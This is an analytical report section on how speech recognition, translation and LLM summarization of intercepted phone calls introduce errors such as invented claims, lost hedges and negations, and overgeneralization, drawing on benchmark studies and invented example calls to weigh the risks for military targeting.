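IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran a large program on this kind of cascade. In the program, called MATERIAL (Machine Translation for English Retrieval of Information in Any Language), teams built systems that take a query in English, search text and speech in languages with little training material, and give an English-speaking analyst summaries of what they find. *Beyond Ranked Lists* (Agarwal, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these systems, SARAL. In the program's third phase, SARAL beat the other teams' systems in five of six tests in Farsi, Kazakh and Georgian.

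The program scored search with a measure called actual query weighted value. *Segmenting Subtitles for Correcting ASR Segmentation Errors* (2021) gives the formula, which averages the following over all queries:

1 − (P_miss + β × P_false alarm)

P_miss is the share of relevant documents that the system fails to return, and P_false alarm is the share of irrelevant ones that it returns. The researchers set β to 40. A perfect system scores 1, a system that returns nothing scores 0, and one that returns everything scores −39. In a collection with 10,000 irrelevant calls, returning 100 of them lowers the score as much as missing 40% of the relevant ones. This weighting suits an analyst who has no time for irrelevant calls. An intelligence service that fears missing a warning of an attack might choose a much smaller β.

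*Cross-language Sentence Selection via Data Augmentation and Rationale Training* (2021) used Somali, Swahili and Tagalog collections in which human judges had decided which documents were relevant to each query. Its system searched only the most likely transcript of each recording, so it could not find a word that the recognizer had ranked second.

Relevance is an easier standard to meet than accuracy. If an analyst searches for road closures, a system gets full credit for finding the brother's call, even if its summary wrongly mentions a bomb. High search scores therefore don't establish that an analyst could rely on the summaries.

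The program did produce evidence on how errors arise between stages. Recognizers often output words without sentence breaks, while translation systems expect sentences. *Subtitles to Segmentation* (2020) describes a model trained on subtitles to insert the breaks. In Lithuanian, better breaks raised the search score by as much as 0.125 but did not improve BLEU, the translation score, so a team measuring only BLEU would have missed the benefit. On Lithuanian conversations, the recordings most like intercepted calls, only one of the three translation systems had a nonzero search score.

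*Cross-language Information Retrieval* (2021), a survey that discusses MATERIAL, suggests treating speech search in some applications as triage for expert speakers of the language. People can't skim audio the way they skim a page, and speech translation was less accurate than text translation.

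## Benchmark tests of whether summaries of conversations are faithful

A language model can write a false summary even when given a perfect transcript. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how often this happens. A benchmark is a fixed collection of texts with a standard method for scoring models' summaries. Benchmarks of conversations mostly use clean transcripts, so they test the last program in a cascade but not the effect of errors from speech recognition and translation.

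### Ways to get one phone call wrong

Suppose Luis and Marco, the brothers from the invented call, speak again, and a careful person transcribes the conversation. Luis mentions that he drove their cousin Daniel to the clinic on Friday. Marco says he is collecting a parcel from Pablo at the depot on Saturday, and asks Luis to keep quiet about it because it is their mother's birthday present. Luis replies that Pablo still owes him fifty euros and adds, "I'll kill him," and both men laugh, though the transcript doesn't show the laughter.

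| Error | Definition | Example from a summary of this call |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The source rules the statement out | "Marco is collecting the parcel on Friday." |
| Addition | Nothing in the source supports the statement | "Marco will pay Pablo in cash." |
| Wrong speaker | The summary credits one person with another's words | "Luis said that he was collecting a parcel." |
| Wrong referent | A name or pronoun points to the wrong person or thing | "Daniel owes Luis money." |
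| Merged events | Details of separate events end up in one | "Luis drove Daniel to the depot to collect a parcel." |
| Circumstantial inference | The context makes the statement plausible, but nobody said it | "Daniel is ill." |
| Literal reading | A joke or figure of speech becomes a plain statement | "Luis threatened to kill Pablo." |

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which distort material in the source, and extrinsic ones, which add material from outside it. Wrong speakers, wrong referents and merged events are usually intrinsic. They are hard to spot because an analyst who searches the transcript for "Daniel", "depot" and "parcel" will find all three, even if the summary misstates how they are connected.

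*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), a study partly funded by IARPA, added errors that arise only in conversations, such as putting the speakers' turns in the wrong order. If a man says yes before he hears a plan, a summary that reverses the two turns wrongly shows him agreeing to take part.

The term "circumstantial inference" comes from *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024). In one conversation from the paper, a man and a woman argue over who will fetch Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4's summary called Johnny "their son", though neither speaker had said so. The researchers explain that people leave out what they both already know, which gives a summarizer gaps to fill. They think such guesses can be reasonable in everyday chat but matter more in medicine, where a model might infer diabetes from talk about blood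 sugar.

"Daniel is ill" is the same kind of guess, since Daniel may work at the clinic. If there was a firefight nearby on Thursday, an analyst who reads that Daniel is ill could mistake him for a wounded fighter.

### How well people agree on errors

The basic way to measure faithfulness is to have people compare each summary with its source and mark whatever the source doesn't support. This is slow, and the annotators often disagree. Ferracane and colleagues hired two linguists as fact-checkers, and the passages the linguists marked matched with an F1 score of about 67%.

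*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used 11 annotators, most of them experts on hallucination, and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.75 on whether a summary was faithful or clearly wrong, but fell to 0.58 when the researchers included a category for questionable cases. Before the annotators discussed their answers, agreement could be as low as 0. The researchers concluded that even professionals miss errors.

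Annotators also miss errors that they would accept if someone pointed them out. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), a language model flagged further possible errors in summaries that people had already annotated, and human reviewers kept the ones they agreed with. This raised the number of recorded errors by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131.

Annotators can find similar numbers of errors but disagree about where they are. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), one person marked 176 errors and another marked 154 in the same texts, but the passages they marked overlapped little. Such annotations may be good enough for estimating an average error rate, but they are much less useful to an officer who has to correct a particular summary before it goes into a target folder.

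### Automatic checks

Researchers have long tried to automate human annotation because it is expensive. The older measures count the words a summary shares with a human-written one, so replacing "pump" with "bomb" barely changes the score. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment checkers matched human judgments of faithfulness more closely. An entailment checker is a model that estimates whether a source implies a statement. It should reject "Marco is collecting the parcel on Friday", because Marco said Saturday.

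*FEQA* (2020) uses a question-answering check, which turns the summary into questions and answers them from the source. For the same sentence, the question would be when Marco is collecting the parcel, and the two texts would give different days. The method can easily miss a joke, because if the question is whom Luis said he would kill, the answer is Pablo in both texts.

Simpler programs compare items such as dates. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026), which concerns summaries in several languages, treats an item as hallucinated if it appears in the machine summary but in neither the source nor a reference summary. This test would catch an invented date but miss every example in the table of errors, because all the names and days in those examples also occur in the call.

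Ferracane and colleagues tested two entailment checkers and two question-answering checks on summaries written by language models. All four had a balanced accuracy between 40% and 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful items that a checker accepts and the share of unfaithful items that it rejects, so a program that accepts everything scores 50%.

In *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024), the same two entailment checkers did better on longer conversations, scoring 63% to 81% on single sentences. Many of the errors in that test added information from outside the conversation, and automatic checkers find such errors more easily than others.

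### Scoring one claim at a time

More recent benchmarks split each summary into single claims, and a language model then judges each claim against the source. If a summary has K claims, and v_k is 1 when the source supports claim k and 0 when it doesn't, then

Faithfulness = (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_K) / K

For example, the summary "On Saturday, Marco will collect a parcel from Pablo at the depot. He asked Luis to keep it secret. Daniel is ill." contains six claims: Marco will collect a parcel, it will come from Pablo, the pickup is on Saturday, it is at the depot, Luis was asked to keep it secret, and Daniel is ill. The call supports all but the last, so the score is 5/6, or about 83%.

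In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) used this formula on 50,400 summaries. They instructed the judge to accept claims that are stated in the conversation or can be inferred from it. A judge following those instructions might well accept "Daniel is ill" and give the same summary 100%. The formula also gives every claim equal weight, so an invented bomb lowers the score by the same amount as a wrong meeting place.

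The team tested seven language models as judges against the majority view of human annotators. The best, DeepSeek-V3.2, reached a balanced accuracy of 87%, and GPT-4o reached 77%. These figures may be slightly too high, because the annotators could consult other language models on difficult claims.

Even a score of 87% leaves many errors undetected. The score is the average of two rates, the share of supported claims the judge accepted and the share of unsupported claims it rejected. Across the whole benchmark the judge accepted about 95% of claims, so it must have accepted at least about 95% of the supported ones. If it also scored 87% on the benchmark, it rejected at most about 79% of the unsupported claims and missed at least a fifth of them.

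Results from other tests of judges vary widely. The best detector in the original FaithBench study had a balanced accuracy of 58%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) later reported 84% on that benchmark for OpenAI's o3-mini with a new prompting method.

Ramnath and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a detailed list of error types, but the models still scored only 67% and 68% as judges on conversations with stricter annotation. Both were weakest on changed meanings, which include misread idioms and questions that become statements. GPT-5 scored 55% on these and Claude 52%, barely better than guessing. The researchers suspect that the models accept changes of meaning that their fairly strict annotators did not.

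A military that used such a judge to screen intercept summaries would remove some bad ones, but the judge would be worst at catching mistakes like reporting a pump as a bomb. Running the judge several times wouldn't necessarily help. In Tang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 gave nearly the same answers on every run, but its balanced accuracy on sentences about the main topics of interviews was only 65%.

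### How far error rates have fallen

At first glance, the published results suggest that summaries improved enormously and then got worse again:

| Study | Material and model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues, 2020 | News articles in one sentence, several early models | Errors in over 70% of summaries |
| Ferracane and colleagues, 2024 | Short everyday conversations, GPT-4 | Errors in about 23% of summaries |
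| Tang and colleagues, 2024 | Main topics of interviews and council meetings, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Errors in 22% and 11% of summaries |
| Ramnath and colleagues, 2026 | Chats with an AI assistant, Llama 3.3 70B | Errors in 70% of summaries |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | Six kinds of conversation, GPT-5 | 3.6% of claims unsupported |

Much of the difference comes from whether researchers report the share of claims or the share of summaries with errors. If 5% of claims are unsupported and the errors are independent, at least one error appears in 23% of five-claim summaries and 64% of twenty-claim summaries. The summaries in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark averaged about 22 claims.

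The 70% figure from Ramnath and colleagues also depends on how strictly they defined hallucination. They counted reversed turns and any added explanation of a speaker's motives, and they tested a single, relatively small model on 192 chats. The figure doesn't mean that summaries are as bad as in 2020, when models invented people. For example, one of the early models in Maynez and colleagues' study turned the politician Zac Goldsmith into "Nigel Goldsmith".

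FaithBench found clear errors in 39% of GPT-4o's summaries, but its passages were chosen because automatic detectors disagreed on them. The figure therefore applies to difficult cases and is a poor guide to the average error rate.

In the fairest comparison, Zhou and colleagues gave 28 models the same 1,800 English conversations, from short chats to long meetings and film scripts, and simply asked for summaries. All 28 models scored between 91% and 96.4% for faithfulness. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 96.3%, and GPT-5, released the following August, scored 96.4%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The error rate seems to have hardly changed over those nine months, though newer models now exist and may do better.

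Models that reason in writing before they answer were no more faithful than ordinary models, and sometimes less. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 93.9%, and the ordinary version scored 95.3%. This may be because a model that reasons longer about a conversation draws more inferences from it.

The kinds of error have changed more clearly. Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the language models' errors in Ferracane and colleagues' study, but only 1% of those by BART, an older summarizer. BART mostly made logical errors and wrote some ungrammatical text. When it mixed people up, it had usually attached a pronoun to the wrong person, whereas the language models more often attributed one person's words or actions to another. The language models' errors are more plausible and so harder to notice.

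Human summaries weren't a reliable standard either. Zhou and colleagues scored the summaries people had written for the original collections and found that the conversations supported only 82% of the claims in them, a lower share than for the weakest model. Many of these summaries were very short and followed the conventions of a particular collection, and a journalist summarizing an interview may have known things that nobody said in it. The result doesn't show how well a trained linguist would do, but it is a good reason to test linguists' gists in the same way before assuming they are better.

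### Supported claims and missing remarks

If the program deletes "Daniel is ill" from the example summary, its faithfulness score rises to 100%. The summary then says Marco is collecting a parcel in secret but leaves out that it is his mother's birthday present. The call supports every claim, but the summary makes an innocent errand look like a handover of weapons or money.

Omission needs a separate measure. Zhou and colleagues listed the key facts of each conversation and counted how many of them appeared in the summary:

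Completeness = key facts in the summary / all key facts

Suppose the key facts of the call are the trip to the clinic, the collection of the parcel, the parcel's purpose as a birthday present, and Pablo's debt. The example summary includes only the collection, so its completeness is 1/4. If whoever wrote the list had left out the birthday present as unimportant, the score would rise to 1/3, and the summary would no longer be marked down for omitting it.

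Newer models have clearly improved in completeness. Average completeness was 60% for GPT-4o and 82% for GPT-5, and on meetings it rose from 37% to 81%. This is a real gain for an intelligence service that loses most of its material because nobody listens to it. But a summary with twice as many claims and the same error rate also has twice as many false claims.

The list of key facts came mainly from another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which proposed facts and reviewed its own choices. Four of the researchers settled the doubtful cases. The list was meant to capture the central content of each conversation. A remark that would clear somebody of suspicion, like "it's for Mum", may be brief and beside the main point, so a summary can score well on completeness and still omit it.

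Ramnath and colleagues used a broader test, which checked whether each summary reflected every turn except greetings. About 30% of the summaries missed at least one turn, most often in the middle of the conversation, which is where Marco's explanation comes in the call. An analyst who sees only the summary can look up an invented claim but can't tell that anything is missing.

To measure the omissions that matter most to them, militaries could have linguists go through a set of old calls and mark every remark that weakens the case against a speaker. Testers could then count how many of those remarks appear in the machine summaries. A program that kept 95% of the incriminating remarks but only 60% of the exonerating ones would be biased, even if every sentence it wrote were faithful.

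### When the query suggests the answer

Analysts may ask what a call contains about weapons or about one man, rather than for a general summary, and what they ask for can affect the summary's error rate.

Tang and colleagues asked five language models to summarize 50 broadcast interviews and 50 city council meetings, focusing on three topics in each. Professional annotators then checked 3,966 summary sentences. They also labeled each topic as main, or as marginal if the speakers had barely discussed it.

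| Sentences with errors | Main topics | Marginal topics |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, average of five models | 17.5% | 27.8% |
| Council meetings, average of five models | 14.4% | 27.8% |
| Interviews, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.8% | 13.6% |
| Council meetings, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.4% | 9.4% |

When asked about a marginal topic, most of the models added information from outside the conversation. GPT-3.5 Turbo did this much less. It often wrote about something else instead, and occasionally stated that the speakers had not discussed the topic. These models are old, and current ones probably make fewer such errors, but the test shows that asking about a particular topic can lead a model to supply information that the conversation lacks.

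The topics were ordinary ones another language model had found in the conversations, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens when an analyst asks for incriminating content. The effect could be larger then, because the request specifies the kind of evidence the analyst hopes to find. If an analyst asks what Luis and Marco say about weapons, the correct answer is "nothing", but a model trained to be helpful could combine the secret parcel, the depot and "I'll kill him" into a paragraph that seems to answer the question.

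Even a low error rate could make most reports false, because most calls have nothing to do with weapons. Suppose analysts run the query on 10,000 calls, of which 50 mention weapons, and the model wrongly reports weapons in 1% of the others. It would produce about 100 false reports, so even if it found all 50 genuine calls, two out of three reports would be false. The 1% is invented, but a military could measure the real rate by running its queries on calls that linguists know to be harmless. It could also instruct the model to say so when the speakers did not mention the subject, and test how often it does.

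### From benchmarks to intercepts

Most, but not all, of the differences between intercepts and benchmark conversations make faithful summaries harder. Many phone calls are short and have only two speakers. Zhou and colleagues found that most models covered the content of short everyday chats far better than that of long meetings, but almost every model's summaries were least faithful on these chats. GPT-5 scored 98.2% for faithfulness on meetings and 93.1% on everyday chats. If errors were independent, a score of 93.1% would mean that about three in ten five-claim summaries contained an unsupported claim. A phone call between two brothers is much more like an everyday chat than a meeting, so the headline figure of 96.4% is probably too optimistic for such a call, even with a perfect transcript.

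Benchmark conversations are also mostly complete, whereas an intercept may begin in the middle or contain only one side. If summaries contain guesses because speakers leave things unsaid, they will probably contain more when half the conversation is missing. Researchers could easily test this by deleting the first half of each benchmark conversation and scoring the new summaries against what remains.

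The people in benchmark conversations have no reason to hide what they mean. Linguists wrote many of the everyday chats, and medical professionals acted out many of the consultations. When a speaker uses a code word, such as "watermelon" for a bomb, a faithful summary keeps it. Keeping the word is also more useful than replacing it with an interpretation, because analysts can still recognize the code if they know it and aren't stuck with an interpretation they doubt.

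A summary can keep to the speaker's words and still misrepresent a joke. Ferracane and colleagues describe a conversation in which a woman mocks the singer Fergie's performance of the national anthem. The summary states that she likes it, even though the text contains clues to the mockery. When the only clue is laughter, a model working from a transcript has no evidence of the joke. A summary that quotes "I'll kill him" and gives the time in the recording would at least let an analyst hear how Luis said it. Another reason to quote is that *FEQA* found more frequent errors in summaries that copy less from their source. But choosing the quotation still requires judgment, because "I'll kill him" looks worse without the mention of the fifty euros.

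Tang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both used only English conversations, so their results don't cover the choices a model makes when it summarizes Arabic or Persian speech in another language. Ramnath and colleagues looked for summaries that assume a speaker's gender or race and found none, but their speakers were labeled "Human" and "Assistant". A model summarizing Spanish in English has far more opportunity to call an unknown person "he", because a Spanish verb such as *viene* can appear without a subject.

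Shared names can also mislead analysts who combine many calls. Some FaithBench passages deliberately combine facts about two unrelated people in the same profession to test whether models confuse them. Intelligence files can combine facts this way by accident, for example if two men named Daniel phoned the same depot in the same week. If a summarizer merges the two men, each detail may still be traceable to a real call, so an analyst who checks the details one at a time could confirm all of them without noticing that they describe different people.

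## Tests of whether hedges, negation and attribution survive

In the first invented call, a man had heard that somebody might bring a pump on Thursday if the road opened. The summary "A man will bring a pump on Thursday" gets the object and day right but turns a conditional rumor into a plan. Faithfulness scores give such an error no special weight. Some researchers have tested directly whether summaries keep such qualifications, though mostly on written text and rarely in Arabic.

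### Words that limit a claim

A hedge is a word or construction a speaker uses to limit commitment to a claim. Negation, questions and irony work differently, but losing them has a similar effect, because the text then asserts something the speaker did not. Most of the examples here are in Palestinian Arabic.

| Marker | What a caller might say | A summary without it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability word | *Yimkin yiji*, "Maybe he'll come" | "He will come." |
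| Condition | *Iza fatahu it-tariq*, "If they open the road" | "They are opening the road." |
| Hearsay | *Biqulu*, "They say", before a claim about a bridge | "The bridge is closed." |
| Negation | *Ba'rafish*, "I don't know" | "The caller knows." |
| Question | *Biji bukra?*, "Is he coming tomorrow?" | "He is coming tomorrow." |
| Irony | "Wonderful, so he's a general now." | "The man has become a general." |
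| Religious or polite formula | *Inshallah*, "God willing", after a promise | "He promised to come." |

In Palestinian Arabic, the ending *-sh* can negate a verb by itself. *Ba'raf* means "I know" and *ba'rafish* means "I don't know", so a speech recognizer that misses the end of the word on a bad line reverses the meaning of the sentence.

*Inshallah* literally means "if God wills". People say it when making a firm promise, expressing a hope, or politely avoiding a no, and often only the tone and the history between the callers show which. Every use reads as a promise if the phrase is left out, or as a hope if it is translated as "hopefully". A literal translation keeps the ambiguity, but an analyst who doesn't know how ordinary the phrase is could mistake it for religious fervor.

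Some languages mark the source of a claim in the verb. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) describes these evidential markers, which indicate whether a speaker witnessed an event, inferred it or heard about it from someone else. A Turkish speaker who saw a man arrive would typically say *geldi*, and one who only heard about it or inferred it would say *gelmiş*. Both become "he came" in English unless the translator adds a word such as "apparently".

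### Why they disappear

A summarizer has to leave something out, and "maybe" is easy to drop. It is short, and callers say it so often that it frequently expresses no real doubt, as in "maybe we should eat". A good summary can't keep every "maybe", so the program has to work out which ones matter.

The usual automatic scores give little credit for preserving a hedge. *ACES* (2022), a collection of deliberately flawed translations for testing such scores, includes a German sentence about a rule that could end a freedom. The good translation finishes with "this freedom could end" and the bad one with "this freedom will end", while the human reference translation has "might". A score that only counts words shared with the reference would rate the two translations equally, because the reference contains neither "could" nor "will".

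Earlier research found that automatic quality scores also often misjudge whether a translation has kept a "not", so Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge this in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) treats claims that exaggerate scope, exclusivity or certainty as a separate kind of error, and links them to models' tendency to omit hedges. There is no standard score for such claims, so the paper used indirect measures, including a program that rates how certain each sentence sounds on a scale from 1 to 6.

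Languages also divide possibility and obligation differently, so a translator can't always replace one word with another. *Use of Modality and Negation in Semantically-Informed Syntactic MT* (2015) cites research on this difficulty from as early as 1994. The translation system it describes attached labels for modality (meanings such as "may" and "must") and negation to the structure of each sentence. A modern language model has to learn these distinctions from examples.

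### Negation

Current models translate "not" well. Nguyen and colleagues tested six open models with one to twelve billion parameters, small by current standards, on 216 sentences in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, each with an affirmative and a negated version. The models almost always preserved whether a sentence was affirmative or negated, though they did slightly worse on the negated ones.

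The researchers also looked inside the models for the reason. They subtracted a model's average internal activity on affirmative sentences from its activity on negated ones to get a pattern for negation. Adding this pattern while the model translated an affirmative sentence usually inserted a "not", and subtracting it from a negated sentence usually removed the "not". In the largest model, Gemma-3-12B, this worked for 84% to 100% of eligible sentences, depending on the language. A pattern computed from English also worked on the other languages. Models seem to represent negation similarly across languages, which would help explain why it survives translation. The experiment covered only negation, so it doesn't show whether hedges such as "maybe" work the same way.

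The test sentences were also easier than phone calls. The researchers left out sentences with verbs such as "think" and "believe", which ruled out remarks like "I don't think he's coming". Their separate Arabic set had 100 short pairs and used only one form of negation, a word placed before the verb, so it did not cover the Palestinian negative suffix *-sh*. The models worked from clean text, whereas speech recognition on a bad line produces text with errors.

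Models are much worse at answering questions that contain a negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that recent models gave the same answer with and without the "not" in 37% to 71% of cases. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. Their new training method reduced these failures and harmed the models' other abilities less than ordinary retraining did.

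This weakness may never affect a program that only condenses a call, but it could affect a chatbot that searches many intercepts. If an analyst asks which of five men did not go to the depot, the chatbot may name one who did, even if every translation is correct.

### Hedges in transcribed speech

The test closest to summarizing intercepts used videos of people talking about health. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, transcribed 74 long Japanese YouTube videos with Whisper and had another model correct the transcripts. They then shortened each transcript in three ways: a small language model, Qwen2, wrote a summary; a retrieval system picked out passages that seemed relevant; and an extraction program copied the sentences about health verbatim.

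The researchers counted two kinds of hedge. Conversational hedges included the Japanese for "maybe", "I wonder" and "I feel that", while formal ones included "probably" and "it is considered that". Conversational hedges were about four-fifths less frequent per word in the summaries than in the transcripts. Formal hedges became more common, but not by enough to make up for the loss. Words expressing certainty also became rarer, so the summaries weren't simply more confident. Their style had shifted from conversation towards that of an explanatory article.

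Counting words can't show whether a particular claim was still hedged in the summary. The list of conversational hedges includes *nanka* ("kind of"), which people often use as a filler, so part of the drop was harmless. Replacing "I feel that it works" with "it possibly works" may also be acceptable. But some of the lost words presumably expressed real doubt, and a reader of the summary couldn't tell where they had been.

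Wake and colleagues also tested how the shortening affected a decision. They asked a second model to label each video as real or fake medical information:

| What the model received | Fake videos it labeled real (of 64) | Real videos it labeled fake (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1 | 6 |
| Extracted sentences | 9 | 4 |
| Retrieved passages | 14 | 3 |
| Summary | 32 | 2 |

The summaries made false medical claims look credible half the time. This doesn't clearly favor full transcripts, because with them the model called nearly everything fake, including most of the real videos. Lost hedges are one possible reason the false claims looked credible. Another is that the summaries contained less emotional language and more institutional and technical terms, which may have made bad advice sound authoritative. An intercept summary in the style of an intelligence report could have the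 same effect on an analyst.

Extraction changed the rate of hedges very little because it copied whole sentences. But one of the researchers checked eight videos by hand and found that the program had picked out only 192 of 845 relevant sentences. Military designers would also have to choose between summaries that cover more of the call but change the speaker's words, and quotations that keep those words but miss most of what was said.

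Designers could also add a program that searches the transcript for hedges and checks whether each one is in the summary. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) reported surprisingly good results at finding hedges in transcribed speech, even though the models had learned mostly from written text. It left open whether the models could interpret each hedge, which they would need to do to distinguish real uncertainty from a verbal habit.

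### When one event becomes a habit

A summary can keep a hedge and still claim too much. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries widened a claim from a limited group to a whole category (as when "patients in this trial" becomes "patients"), changed the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation.

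A summary of an intercept could extend a claim about some people to their whole group, changing "two of the cousins carried boxes" to "the family carries boxes". It could also turn a past event into a habit, changing "he went by the north road" to "he uses the north road". A single trip would then look like a pattern of behavior, which is much stronger evidence of a person's function. Finally, it could turn a description into a recommendation, changing "the house is empty at night" to advice to search it at night.

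The summaries had about twice the odds of drawing a broad conclusion that the original abstracts had. The researchers also gave some models an instruction to avoid inaccuracies, and for most models this made the results worse. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, and the summaries compared with them as follows:

| Model | Broad conclusions after a simple request | After a request to avoid inaccuracies |
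|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies in the prompt may have made them more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. They didn't test this explanation, or an instruction that lists what to preserve, such as "keep every condition and state who said it", which might work better. Adding "be accurate" to a request for a summary may not help an officer get a more accurate one.

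Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, helped more. At a temperature of 0, a model nearly always picks the most likely word. Reducing the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. If half the summaries had a broad conclusion at 0.7, about 19% would have one at 0.

Most of the newer models did worse than the older ones, but ChatGPT-4.5, the newest, drew broad conclusions in 41 summaries, fewer than GPT-4 Turbo or ChatGPT-4o. The researchers think that people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones, which would teach models to overstate. These models are all old now, and later evidence is thinner, but *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 still preferred sweeping statements for reporting science, while the people in the study disliked them. That was a stated preference,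 and the model might behave differently when it summarizes.

The comparison with human writers is more useful for intelligence work. Medical experts had already summarized 100 of the articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, and their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. The experts are more like a trained linguist who writes for analysts than like the people who write benchmark summaries in a hurry. But they worked from published articles and their peers could see the results, while a linguist on a wartime shift works under harder conditions.

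The study used scientific writing, and broad conclusions aren't always wrong. Many of the model summaries also kept words such as "suggests" and "may". They conveyed roughly the right degree of certainty but extended the claim to more people or to the present day, so a check that only looks for hedges would have passed them.

### What a model takes "possible" to mean

Even when a hedge survives, the program may use it for a different probability than the analyst takes it to mean. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven expressions, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people.

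The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most of the other expressions, the models' numbers were somewhat higher than people's. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 percent on average and people at about 37. Some people take "possible" to mean close to zero and others close to fifty. A model that treats it as an even chance agrees with the second group, so it can overstate the likelihood when a linguist or analyst has used the word to mean a remote chance.

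The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and later asked the same model what number the word meant. Most models gave a number close to the original, but a few did no better than chance. Asking for reasons made each model's answers more consistent but increased the differences between models. If an agency changes suppliers, the same word in its summaries may therefore stand for a different degree of doubt.

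Callers use these words about particular events, though, and a model may have its own expectations about those events. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) used sentences in which a speaker believes something is, say, unlikely, and asked models for the probability from the speaker's point of view. According to Petridis and colleagues' summary, models gave a higher number when they rated the statement itself as true, and did so much more than people. A model that has learned from intelligence files in which suspects often move weapons could read "maybe he'll bring the bomb" as a stronger claim than "maybe he'll bring the cake", and its summary would then attribute the model's own confidence to the caller.

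### How a news report lost its conditions

News reports change in similar ways when others retell them. Some retellings of the Associated Press article about the "payment" error dropped its careful qualifications.

One retelling is in the public monitor of AI incidents run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A language model wrote the entry, *US Tech-Enabled AI Errors Lead to Wrongful Killings in Gaza and Lebanon*, and the page labels the text as AI-generated. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, whom the Associated Press had interviewed for the original article, gave another retelling in an August 2026 broadcast, Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. Two news sites also made the claims stronger, in Jordan News' *AP Report* and Quds News Network's *They Make More Targets Faster*.

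| Associated Press | Retelling |
|---|---|
| The error "could have added people speaking about payments to target lists" | The models "added people to a targeting list" (Khlaaf, on Democracy Now!) |
| Students "could have been wrongly flagged" | "Wrongful targeting, including high school students" (OECD) |
| An officer worried that young colleagues "would jump to conclusions" | Pressure on young officers was "often leading to mistakes" (Jordan News) |
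| Civilian deaths were "fueling fears" about the tools' part in them | The systems were "involved in targeting decisions and killing innocent people" (Quds News Network) |

The OECD entry's phrase "wrongful targeting" has some support, because the Associated Press also quoted an officer who said more broadly that he had seen targeting mistakes based on bad translations. But the entry goes on to claim that errors in translation and targeting led directly to the killing of civilians. Nobody quoted by the Associated Press connected the mistaken strike in Lebanon with a translation, yet the entry reads as though these separate stories were a single chain of cause and effect.

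Only the source articles would show whether the model introduced the stronger claim. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the program writes each summary from three news articles by different outlets, and the OECD does not independently verify them. One of those articles may already have exaggerated the claim, in which case the entry could be a faithful summary. Jordan News, for instance, turned the Associated Press's paraphrase of the officer into a direct quotation about "targeting errors".

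Khlaaf's version shows that people drop conditions too, even when they know the subject well. She also changed the mistaken word from a term for part of a grenade launcher to "payload". Her next sentence made clear that someone had caught the error, so her whole answer conveyed most of the truth. But anyone who quoted only the first sentence would have reported a targeting mistake that, as far as the public record shows, didn't happen.

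### A sentence on its way to a target folder

Suppose a woman tells her sister on the phone, *Qal yimkin yjibo iza it-tariq maftuha*, "He said maybe he will bring it if the road is open." The recognizer gets every word right. The translation is good, and nothing in the later texts is a wild invention. Each version would still justify a different action:

| Stage | Text | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|
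| Transcript | *Qal yimkin yjibo iza it-tariq maftuha* | Listening to earlier calls to find out who "he" is and what he might bring |
| Translation | "He said maybe he will bring it if the road is open." | Searching for other mentions of the object, and finding out whether the road is open |
| Summary | "A man will bring an item when the road opens." | Sending a drone to watch the road and the house |
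| File entry | "Courier. Delivers items by road." | Apparently, proposing him as a target because of his function |

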